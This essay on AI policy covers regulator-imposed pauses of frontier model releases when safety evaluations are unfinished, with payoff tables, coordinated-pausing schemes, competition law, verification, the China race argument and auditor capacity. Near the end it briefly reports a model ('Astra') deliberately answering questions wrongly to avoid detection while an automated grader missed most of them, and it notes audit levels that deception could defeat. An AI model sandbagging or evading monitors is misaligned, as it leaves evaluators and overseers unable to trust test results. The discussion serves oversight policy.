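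Sexton's plan for Third Way comes closer to a general release gate. It would require an independent evaluation of every frontier model before launch and bar the sale of any model that failed. CAISSI could make the decision, or Congress could give that job to licensed auditors. Decisions to block a model would have time limits and be reversible where possible, and defenders of critical infrastructure would get access first. The plan does not cover what happens if the evaluators run out of time, so it would still need a default rule.

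The most serious objection to both plans is that a government could misuse them for political ends, and the Fable 5 directive makes that objection hard to dismiss. Sexton says OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar abilities but received very different treatment, and asks whether the administration was punishing Anthropic after its dispute with the Department of War. The evidence doesn't establish that motive, because the administration never explained its decision. But a developer could reasonably fear that a government with unlimited discretion would use missing reviews as an excuse to delay its critics' models.

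According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that the regulator in Amodei's essay is a single point of failure and that Amodei has no plan for keeping its officials in line. He also thinks expensive rules would help established developers exclude new ones. When Amodei proposed binding regulation in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that he would face the same accusation.

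Careful drafting can address many of these concerns. The law could limit the regulator to acting on listed failures, as one option in Anthropic's framework would, and require it to publish its reasons. A rule that covered only frontier models would leave small developers largely unaffected. A newcomer that reached the frontier would still have to pay for a review, but its model would pose the same risks as an established company's.

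Industry could also influence a public testing centre. Hatheway notes that CAISI, as it was then called, described itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in government and tested models under voluntary agreements. An agency that needs developers' cooperation to test their models has a reason not to upset them. Mandatory access would remove that reason. Separating the testers from the officials who impose a pause would help protect the test results from political pressure.

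A court could check the regulator without technical expertise. Judges are poorly equipped to decide whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, but much better equipped to decide whether an evaluator received twenty days of access, because contracts and access logs record this. US federal courts can issue a temporary restraining order within days, and an order issued without hearing the other side normally expires after 14 days unless the court extends it. A regulator's emergency pause could have a similar limit.

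In Cedar's case, the regulator could order the sixteen-day extension because the evaluator had certified that the tests were unfinished. It did not have to find that Cedar was dangerous. The developer could ask a court to lift the order if the evaluator had misreported its access, or if a qualified substitute had already done the missing tests. The developer could also appeal the regulator's final decision at the end of the extension.

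## Pausing while rivals continue

Cedar's developer might agree to wait for the missing tests if it knew that its closest rival would also wait to finish testing. Usually it can't know this, because outsiders can see a launch but can't easily tell whether the review behind it was complete.

### Why both developers release

Suppose Cedar and the rival's model each need sixteen more working days of testing. If both developers launch on the same day, each earns $100 million. If one launches sixteen days ahead, it takes $50 million of business from the other. Each release with an unfinished review costs both developers an expected $20 million, because an accident with either model would drive away customers and bring stricter rules for both.

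| | Rival waits | Rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar's developer waits | $100 million each | Cedar's developer $30 million, rival $130 million |
| Cedar's developer releases now | Cedar's developer $130 million, rival $30 million | $60 million each |

Cedar's developer is $30 million better off releasing now, whatever the rival does. The rival is in the same position, so both release and earn $60 million each, although each would have earned $100 million if both had waited. The table leaves out any harm to the public.

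The amounts are invented, but the same thing happens whenever a developer earns more by launching first than it loses by leaving its own review unfinished. A fine of more than $30 million for releasing early would make waiting the better choice for both.

Developers release models repeatedly, so they might not need a fine to enforce a promise to pause. Each could pause only if the other did, and respond to a broken promise by not pausing at the next release. A developer that cheated would gain $30 million now and, if caught, lose $40 million at the next release, so cheating would be profitable unless the chance of getting caught was above 75%.

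A shortage of evaluators makes waiting even harder. Suppose only one team can do the biological tests, and Cedar is first in the queue. If both developers wait, Cedar launches on day 16 and the rival's model on day 32. The rival loses $50 million of business even though nobody broke a rule.

| One shared team, Cedar first | Rival waits | Rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar's developer waits | Cedar's developer $150 million, rival $50 million | Cedar's developer $30 million, rival $130 million |
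| Cedar's developer releases now | Cedar's developer $130 million, rival $30 million | $60 million each |

If Cedar's developer waits, the rival now gains $80 million by releasing, up from $30 million. Cedar's developer would rather wait if the rival waited, because its place in the queue protects its lead. But it can expect the rival to release, in which case it does better by releasing too. The fine needed to keep both waiting rises to more than $80 million.

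A developer could also book the team for a model that isn't ready, just to delay its rival. Evaluators could discourage this by giving the slot to the next developer if the first doesn't deliver its model on time.

### What competition has done to commitments

Anthropic dropped its original pause pledge in February 2026 and no longer promises to pause when it lacks a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). If every developer paused only when it had such a lead, at most one would have to pause, and in a close race none would. Tech Trenches describes a later pledge, from June, to slow down only if every rival did the same. The training delay Anthropic announced in November had no such condition.

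*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He adds that they are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If two US companies are three months apart, six weeks is about half the gap between them, but only an eighth to a quarter of the gap with China. A company that paused for six weeks could therefore lose its place among American developers without the United States losing its lead over China.

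Amodei also wrote in October that by holding back Mythos from February to June, Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". A chief executive has reasons to emphasise the sacrifice, and Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic kept releasing other products throughout the autumn. But the company also warned in its share prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue, which is better evidence because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

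Competition can also encourage caution. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice. thezvi likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice to fit in. In the first table, waiting would become the better choice if it brought a developer recruits and customers worth more than $30 million. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise of embedded evaluators, although letting in a few evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than missing a launch date.

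### The coordinated pausing scheme

In 2023 Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a way for developers to stop together. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and any similar models. The developer also restricts access to similar models already in use and stops publishing related research.
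3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause work on their own similar models. They might hear from the developer, a public announcement or a shared auditor.
4. The developer isolates the model and protects it from theft, finds out why it failed, makes it safer and adds controls on its use. An outside body should probably oversee this work.
5. Developers resume once they reach a safety threshold. It may be stricter than the danger threshold that started the pause.

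The scheme comes in four versions, which differ mainly in who has authority over the developers.

| Version | Who tests | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when to resume | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or outsiders | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer | One company that refuses may be enough to cause severe harm |
| Pausing agreement | An auditor | The other developers, through contractual penalties | The developers together | It may break competition law, and a developer can pay the penalty and carry on |
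| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all developers | The auditor | The auditor | Developers may not trust one auditor with so much power |
| Required pausing | An auditor | A regulator | The regulator | Laws take time, and developers may lobby to weaken them |

Alaga and Schuett thought the mutual auditor best balanced effectiveness with what developers might accept, and that the law should eventually require pauses. Practice in 2026 is still closest to the voluntary version. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports Amodei's view that one company abandoning its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public. Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026) reports that American legislation has largely stalled but could move once Democrats take control of Congress in January.

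#### If nobody has done the tests

Every step after the first depends on a test result. Cedar would never trigger the scheme, because its four days of testing found nothing wrong. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in October would not cover a case like Cedar either. According to Tech Trenches, it would have let a judge halt a model only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

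To cover Cedar, the scheme would need a second trigger, such as a statement from the evaluator that planned tests are unfinished. In step 2, Cedar's developer would hold back release and any other use that depends on the missing tests. Step 4 would be finishing the tests, and in step 5 the developer could resume if the results were acceptable.

Step 3 would need the biggest change, because rivals should not normally have to stop. A dangerous ability in one model is evidence that similar models have it too, but missing tests on Cedar are not evidence about a rival's model that has completed its review. If every developer had to pause because Cedar lacked tests, a developer that had fallen behind could halt its rivals by failing to book an evaluator. Alaga and Schuett worry that developers that are behind might trigger a pause to catch up, or that leaders might trigger one dishonestly to keep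 others behind. Rivals need the same rule for their own unreviewed models.

Pausing together makes sense if the missing resource is a valid test. For example, if the only accepted biology test stops working, every model that relies on it is unreviewed for biological risk.

The mutual auditor would also be short of review capacity. In 2023 Alaga and Schuett thought only ARC Evals, now METR, seemed able to do the job, and METR still can't measure every new model. A single auditor would put all the developers in one queue, with the incentives shown in the second table. Alaga and Schuett's alternative, using several auditors, would shorten the queue, but the auditors would find it hard to agree on what counts as a failure.

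### Competition law

An agreement between rivals to hold back their products can look like a cartel. Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, and Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits unreasonable restraints of trade. Alaga and Schuett, who say they are not competition lawyers, warn that American courts may not accept the public benefit of a pause as a defence.

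They suggest that developers make separate commitments without discussing them with each other, and share safety findings through an auditor or regulator. Developers should also keep commercially sensitive information to themselves, avoid any agreement on prices or output that would bring them a profit, and not retaliate against companies that decline to take part. Governments have exempted cooperation on matters of public importance from antitrust law in other industries, and might do the same for AI.

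This advice rules out dealing with the shared queue by having Cedar's developer and its rival agree to launch together on day 32. Neither would lose business to the other, but it would be an agreement between competitors about when to sell. It would probably be legally safer for each developer to sign its own contract with the evaluator, promising not to release until its review is finished. A law requiring the same of every developer would be safer still, since the developers would not have to agree on anything.

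### Checking a pause from outside

Tech Trenches argues that nobody outside Anthropic can check its training delay. Outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see the day training starts, and Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. The blog makes the same complaint about the 14-day rule. Anthropic decides which work counts as exempt safety research, and it does not say in its essay that anyone will log which jobs used the new model.

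This criticism is largely right, though the blog accepts that Anthropic probably did move something, given the prospectus. METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. This is another reason for caution, because a company can delay one training run while speeding up overall.

The evidence needed to verify a pause depends on what the developer says it has stopped.

| Paused activity | Evidence that would help verify it | What might still escape notice |
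|---|---|---|
| General release | The model is not on sale | Use of the model inside another product |
| Internal deployment | Logs of the staff and jobs that used the model, checked by an embedded evaluator | Ordinary research labelled as safety work |
| Training | A planned start date filed in advance, and job records from every computing cluster | Work on an undisclosed cluster, or on better methods for the postponed run |
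| Changes to a model after testing | Matching fingerprints of the tested and released weights | Changes to the tools around the model |

A data centre's electricity use would be weak evidence of whether a developer has paused, because the developer can fill idle chips with other work. Alaga and Schuett advise developers to plan for this. They also suggest that cloud companies check the fingerprints, and that auditors compare how the tested and released models answer secret questions. Whistleblowers could report work missing from the logs.

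A pause to complete a safety review is easier to verify than most pauses, because the evaluator knows whether the review is finished. If the developer files the test plan in advance and the evaluator is allowed to publish which tests it completed, the developer cannot quietly cut the review short.

### The argument from China

An American pause would not bind Chinese developers, even if it were perfectly verified. According to Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026), President Trump opposes slowing down for this reason and says that "whoever wins AI wins". Amodei calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* describes Chinese laboratories as "not far behind"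 in model intelligence, despite democracies' substantial lead in computing power.

In 2023, Alaga and Schuett gave three replies to the concern that China would catch up during a pause. They expected pauses to be too short for that, thought export controls on chips would hold China back, and believed Chinese companies had less incentive to build frontier models because they feared their government's reaction. The first two replies have held up better than the third, which is now weak because Chinese companies follow the leading developers closely.

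ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months, based on release dates. It adds roughly two months because American companies often keep their best models in-house for longer. Much of China's progress depends on following the United States, partly through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. The think tank IFP estimates that America's roughly 16-fold advantage in computing power should give it a 13-month lead, and that distillation closes about half of that lead.

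If American companies delayed each new model by an extra six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of fresh models to learn from. ChinaTalk concludes that release delays would probably preserve the real gap and might even widen it. Restricting computing power or automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. These estimates rest on little evidence about distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new defences have cut the data that copiers collect by 90% to 99%. If those defences last, delaying a release would deny Chinese companies less than ChinaTalk assumes.

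Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argued in November 2025 that safety rules would barely affect the race, because America's advantage in computing power gave it a lead of one to two years. thezvi also thinks the lead is large enough to allow for precautions, and wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included every country. If Amodei would still refuse, then competition with China is not his decisive objection to a pause.

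In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could slow down. Nobody had a clear answer. Without a clear answer, "get ahead first" can justify rejecting any delay, however large the lead.

The delay from a single unfinished review is short enough to favour waiting. Cedar's sixteen working days are about three weeks, or roughly an eighth of a six-month lead, and the developer can keep improving other models in the meantime. The objection is much stronger when the review system has too few staff. In the earlier queue, where three teams faced 36 releases a year, each model waited more than seven months, which is about as long as China's estimated lag. Holding back general release for that long would not by itself set US progress back seven months, but stopping internal use or training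 for that long could erase most of the US lead.

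## How a pause ends and how review capacity can grow

A developer whose model fails a test can work to end the pause by repairing the model or the safeguards, after which the evaluators repeat the test. Cedar's developer has no known fault to repair. It needs sixteen days of biological testing that only an outside evaluator can supply, so doubling its own safety staff would not meet that need. The rule must therefore specify what ends the pause, when someone must review the pause, which model the evaluators test first, and what people may use Cedar for in the meantime.

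### Cedar's pause from start to finish

Suppose a law lets a regulator pause releases, and Cedar's other risks have all had complete, clean reviews. On the planned launch date, day 0, the biology evaluator certifies that it has done four of its twenty days of review. The regulator pauses general release.

Under the order, the pause ends when a qualified biology evaluator has finished the long practical tasks in the original test plan, on the version the developer means to sell, with results below the plan's limit. Requiring only "adequate further testing" would be worse, because the two sides could argue for weeks about what that meant. The order doesn't name the evaluator, so a substitute can do the work. It also covers a developer that obstructs the tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses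 access without good reason, as financial auditors do.

The order also sets a review date, day 16, when the regulator must publish a decision with reasons. If it doesn't, the developer can go to court. The bill for mandatory NSA reviews sets a firmer limit. MeriTalk reports that the bill gives the government 30 days, with one possible 30-day extension, and then permits deployment even if the review is unfinished.

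Meanwhile, a different team, which needs no biologists, spends three days trying to get past a filter that blocks biological questions, and fails. Three days of testing can't prove the filter unbeatable, so the regulator allows a narrower release from day 4, with the filter on and only for customers whose identity the developer has checked. Those customers can start using the model for work such as contracts or code.

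The biology evaluator is busy until day 6 with a model booked earlier. Evaluators currently choose models partly by expected risk and partly by how much they would learn from testing them, according to Brundage and colleagues. Putting the riskiest model first makes sense when developers can release anyway. Under a pause, an untested model isn't on general sale, so the first places should go to models that staff already use inside the company, because those already pose a risk. Booking order is a reasonable rule for the rest. Taking the shortest review first would reduce the average delay. If Cedar needs 16 days and another model needs 4, the reviews would finish after 4 and 20 days instead of 16 and 20. But this rule would keep sending the most novel models to the back of the queue and would reward developers for proposing short test plans.

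On day 8 a disease outbreak begins, and a public health laboratory asks to use Cedar without the filter. The regulator grants named staff a ten-day emergency exception, and the developer logs every question they ask. A rival's launch doesn't count as an emergency, and anyone applying for an exception has to show that waiting would seriously harm someone other than the developer and that no reviewed model can do the job.

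By day 16 the evaluator has done ten of the sixteen days of work. The results so far show no problems, but the hardest tasks remain, so the regulator refuses full release and sets a new date of day 22. The evaluator finishes that day and finds that on one task Cedar gave a novice more help than the limit allows.

Cedar's review is now complete, and the model has failed. The developer can end the pause by fixing it. Retraining takes five days, the evaluator spends three more repeating the failed task and a sample of the others, and the full version goes on sale on day 30. This works only if the evaluator has kept those three days free. Otherwise the developer would go to the back of the queue with a repaired model, and a lack of reviewers would again be holding up the release.

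### What a finished review can establish

Even a full twenty-day review would be at the lowest of the four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs) proposed in *Frontier AI Auditing*. These levels indicate how far readers can trust an audit's conclusion. The paper defines an audit as outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of its systems and practices, based on secure access to non-public information.

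| Level | Length | What auditors get and do | What they could still miss | Rough cost | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Question several versions, with safety filters on or off; run private tests; interview key staff | Abilities that take skill to reveal; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | Achievable |
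| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Partial access to internals, logs and decision records; rerun some company tests; interview staff across departments | Problems in areas they did not sample; hidden training runs | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to models and training data; authority to examine anything; continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
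| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several independent teams; surprise inspections; checks on the computer hardware | Completely new ways to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The paper calls its cost figures very uncertain, and the two later dates depend on large investments. Some of its nearly 50 authors work for evaluators that would gain from more auditing. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the frontier.

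The higher levels cover the whole company because a correct finding about one model can mislead people about the rest. Cedar's clean results would provide no evidence about an internal version with fewer safeguards and permission to change the company's code. Findings also go out of date, so Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list the model version, safeguards and form of release it depends on, and to expire when any of these changes materially.

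An AAL-1 audit is the realistic condition for ending a pause on a single release. An AAL-2 audit takes months and covers much more than one model, so it is better done on a separate schedule, perhaps once a year. METR's eleven-week project at Anthropic resembled an AAL-2 audit in its length, interviews and use of internal records, although it studied the speed of research.

### How far present capacity reaches

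CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on models that were still unreleased. That is about 16 a year since the centre was founded. If 30 models a year each needed separate reviews of biological, hacking and misbehaviour risks, that would require 90 reviews a year. The comparison is rough because the centre may have become faster and its total includes tests done after release. The announcement doesn't give the length or depth of any evaluation.

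The centre's published assessments were the best way for outsiders to judge its work. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the administration stopped the centre from publishing them in June. It adds that the developers' reports on GPT-5.6 and on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by the American centre. This suggests that the American centre may be finding fewer vulnerabilities, but it does some of its testing in classified settings and may report its findings privately.

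The centre received $10 million in each of the last three fiscal years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White* (2026) says this is about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Transformer says the institute has almost six times the centre's funding and over three times its staff. The funding ratios differ mostly because Transformer adds half of a two-year, $10 million loan to the centre's annual funding. Both ratios imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million.

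Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI. UK AISI had over 100 technical staff, METR had 21 to 50 employees, and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. The researchers think evaluators could probably cover the lower assurance levels broadly if they drew on a wider pool of talent, but could not meet universal demand for the highest levels.

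Staffing is a bigger obstacle than funding for audits at AAL-1, the basic level. At the paper's prices, auditing 30 models at that level would cost $9 million to $18 million a year.

### Training and protecting more auditors

Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation scheme with a basic qualification and specialist ones in areas such as biosecurity. People without the qualification could still do limited technical work under a lead auditor, who would be responsible for the whole audit. Brundage and colleagues see universities as the most promising source of recruits, since graduate students and researchers already have many of the skills and could use the extra income. Many other experts own shares in AI companies. They could not lead an audit of a company whose shares they hold directly, but they might do narrow parts of it if they disclosed the holding.

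Legal risk could also deter auditors. A small firm might refuse to examine the most dangerous model because the developer could sue if a critical report hurt the developer's share price. The paper recommends "safe harbours", legal protections for auditors who act in good faith and follow good practice. Even without a law, developers could promise not to retaliate. A separate body would inspect the auditors and could remove their accreditation, much as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States.

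These steps are sensible, but they wouldn't help a developer whose model is already waiting for review, and the paper doesn't estimate how many auditors they would produce or how soon.

### Six ways to add capacity

| Method | Shortage it relieves | Cost or lead time | New dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer fees paid into a pool | People and compute | $18 million a year if 30 releases pay $600,000 each; months to hire | A few paying companies and whoever runs the pool |
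| Public budgets | People and tests | US proposals of $20 million and $100 million a year | Politicians |
| Booking evaluators before training ends | Time | Little money; weeks of notice | The developer's timetable |
| Testing during training | Time | Evaluators working alongside the developer for months | The developer's continued cooperation |
| Shared secure test facilities | Access | Unproven for frontier models | One site and its operator |
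| Automated evaluation | People and time | Mostly computing | The AI models that do the grading |

#### Fees and public money

Unlike a fixed budget, a fee on each release brings in more money as the work grows. Even a $600,000 fee would be far below the FDA's fee of about $4 million for a new drug. Pooling the fees would also stop developers from paying their own evaluators directly. But independence rules for financial auditors can treat a client that supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's income as a threat, and five companies sharing the cost equally would each supply 20%. The companies could also press together for lower fees or gentler reviews. Brundage and colleagues list pools, industry levies and payment by insurers as options, but don't choose between them because there is little evidence on how well they work.

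Public money has been slow to arrive. In June the House science committee approved a bill that would give the American centre $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, told a July committee hearing that the centre needed closer to $100 million, FedScoop reported. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reported on 24 November that House Republicans hope to pass a bill with that larger sum for each year from 2027 to 2029 before the new Congress meets on 3 January. Congress would still have to appropriate the money, and the centre would have to find the staff. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the July hearing that the experts it needs could easily earn more in private companies. He wants to recruit them for temporary "tours of duty".

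New staff would also join an unsettled organisation. The White House removed one director after four days in April, and his successor resigned within months. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move there. Associated Press later found that the centre had no permanent head and that officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. This closeness would be dangerous under a pause rule because an administration could lengthen or shorten a company's wait by reassigning a few testers, though some people think it could bring the centre more influence and money.

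The Federation of American Scientists wants to use federally funded research centres as assessors, which could reduce that danger. The centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, although adding another assessor takes time and money.

Valid tests take a long time to develop, even when they are funded. DualChem came out in October 2026, about 20 months after Scale AI and the government announced their partnership. Scale told FedScoop that it could easily repeat the work in other fields. If so, later tests may come faster, but the government would depend on a company that also sells testing services to private customers.

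#### Earlier testing

Developers know roughly when a training run will end, so they can reserve evaluators while it is still going. If the run finishes late, the evaluators may sit idle, and a deposit from the developer could cover their wages.

Testing checkpoints during training leaves even less to do before launch. If Cedar's evaluator could do twelve of its twenty days of testing on earlier versions, only eight would remain, plus time to repeat the most important tests on the final version. Taylor regards the lack of evaluation teams working alongside developers as the main mistake of the 2023 federal effort. Such teams can find problems early, but they can lose their access at any point during training.

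#### Shared facilities and automation

In a secure test facility, the evaluator can examine a model without being able to copy it, and the developer can't see the evaluator's questions. Such a facility would save each developer from building a separate arrangement for each evaluator. Anthropic and UK AISI have tried software for this from the nonprofit OpenMined, but only on small systems not in commercial use. CAISI, the American centre, began its own work with OpenMined in March (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). In July its parent institute, NIST, announced a platform that grades models on data nobody else has (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). If all reviews relied on a single facility, its closure could delay every one of them, and a break-in could expose several companies' models at once.

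Automation could shorten the queue quickly. With three teams and 30 releases a year, cutting each review from 20 days to 15 would reduce the average wait from 22 days to about 4, as much as hiring a fourth team would. Software can launch tests, restart failed runs and watch for changes after release. Brundage and colleagues expect auditing to rely heavily on automation, but they add that auditors may use the savings for more computing. They also say that open-ended attacks by people remain essential for finding new weaknesses.

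For now, automated grading is a good way to free human reviewers from routine work, but it is a poor basis for ending a pause without them. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that older tests of AI agents might check only whether an agent had booked the right flight and miss a serious mistake along the way. An AI grader can read every step, but it may miss the same kinds of mistakes as the model it is grading, especially if the same company made both. When Astra was told to avoid detection, OpenAI's software failed to flag most of the questions that Astra got wrong on purpose.

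### Can a pause be strict without becoming permanent?

A pause achieves nothing if a token review is enough to end it, but it may never end if it requires a thorough review and reviewers stay scarce. The risk of an endless pause grows with the number of models. If releases start at 30 a year and rise by 20% annually, a regulator would need four review teams in the first year and six by the fourth to keep the average wait to about four days. If it still had only four teams in the fourth year, models would arrive faster than the teams could review them.

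A law that requires reviews must therefore fund more reviewers as releases increase, which is the best argument for a fee on each release. Restricting only a model's untested abilities also helps. Cedar was on sale with its filter from day 4. If no biologist had ever become available, its unfiltered biological abilities would have stayed off the market, which is a reasonable outcome for abilities that nobody can check. A filter on customers' questions can't contain a model that might attack computer systems on its own. If no reviewer became available for such a model, the regulator would have to make a hard decision on each review date, with little new evidence.

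To catch problems early, the regulator could publish quarterly figures on how long pauses lasted and how many ended with the missing tests complete. If most ended without them, the pauses would achieve little. If the typical wait kept growing, the rule would require more reviews than evaluators could supply. Brundage and colleagues want similar quarterly reports on the supply of auditors, and warn that demanding the impossible from auditors encourages them to cut corners. Lawmakers could first apply the requirement to the few models that go furthest beyond anything already reviewed, then extend it as the number of qualified teams rises.
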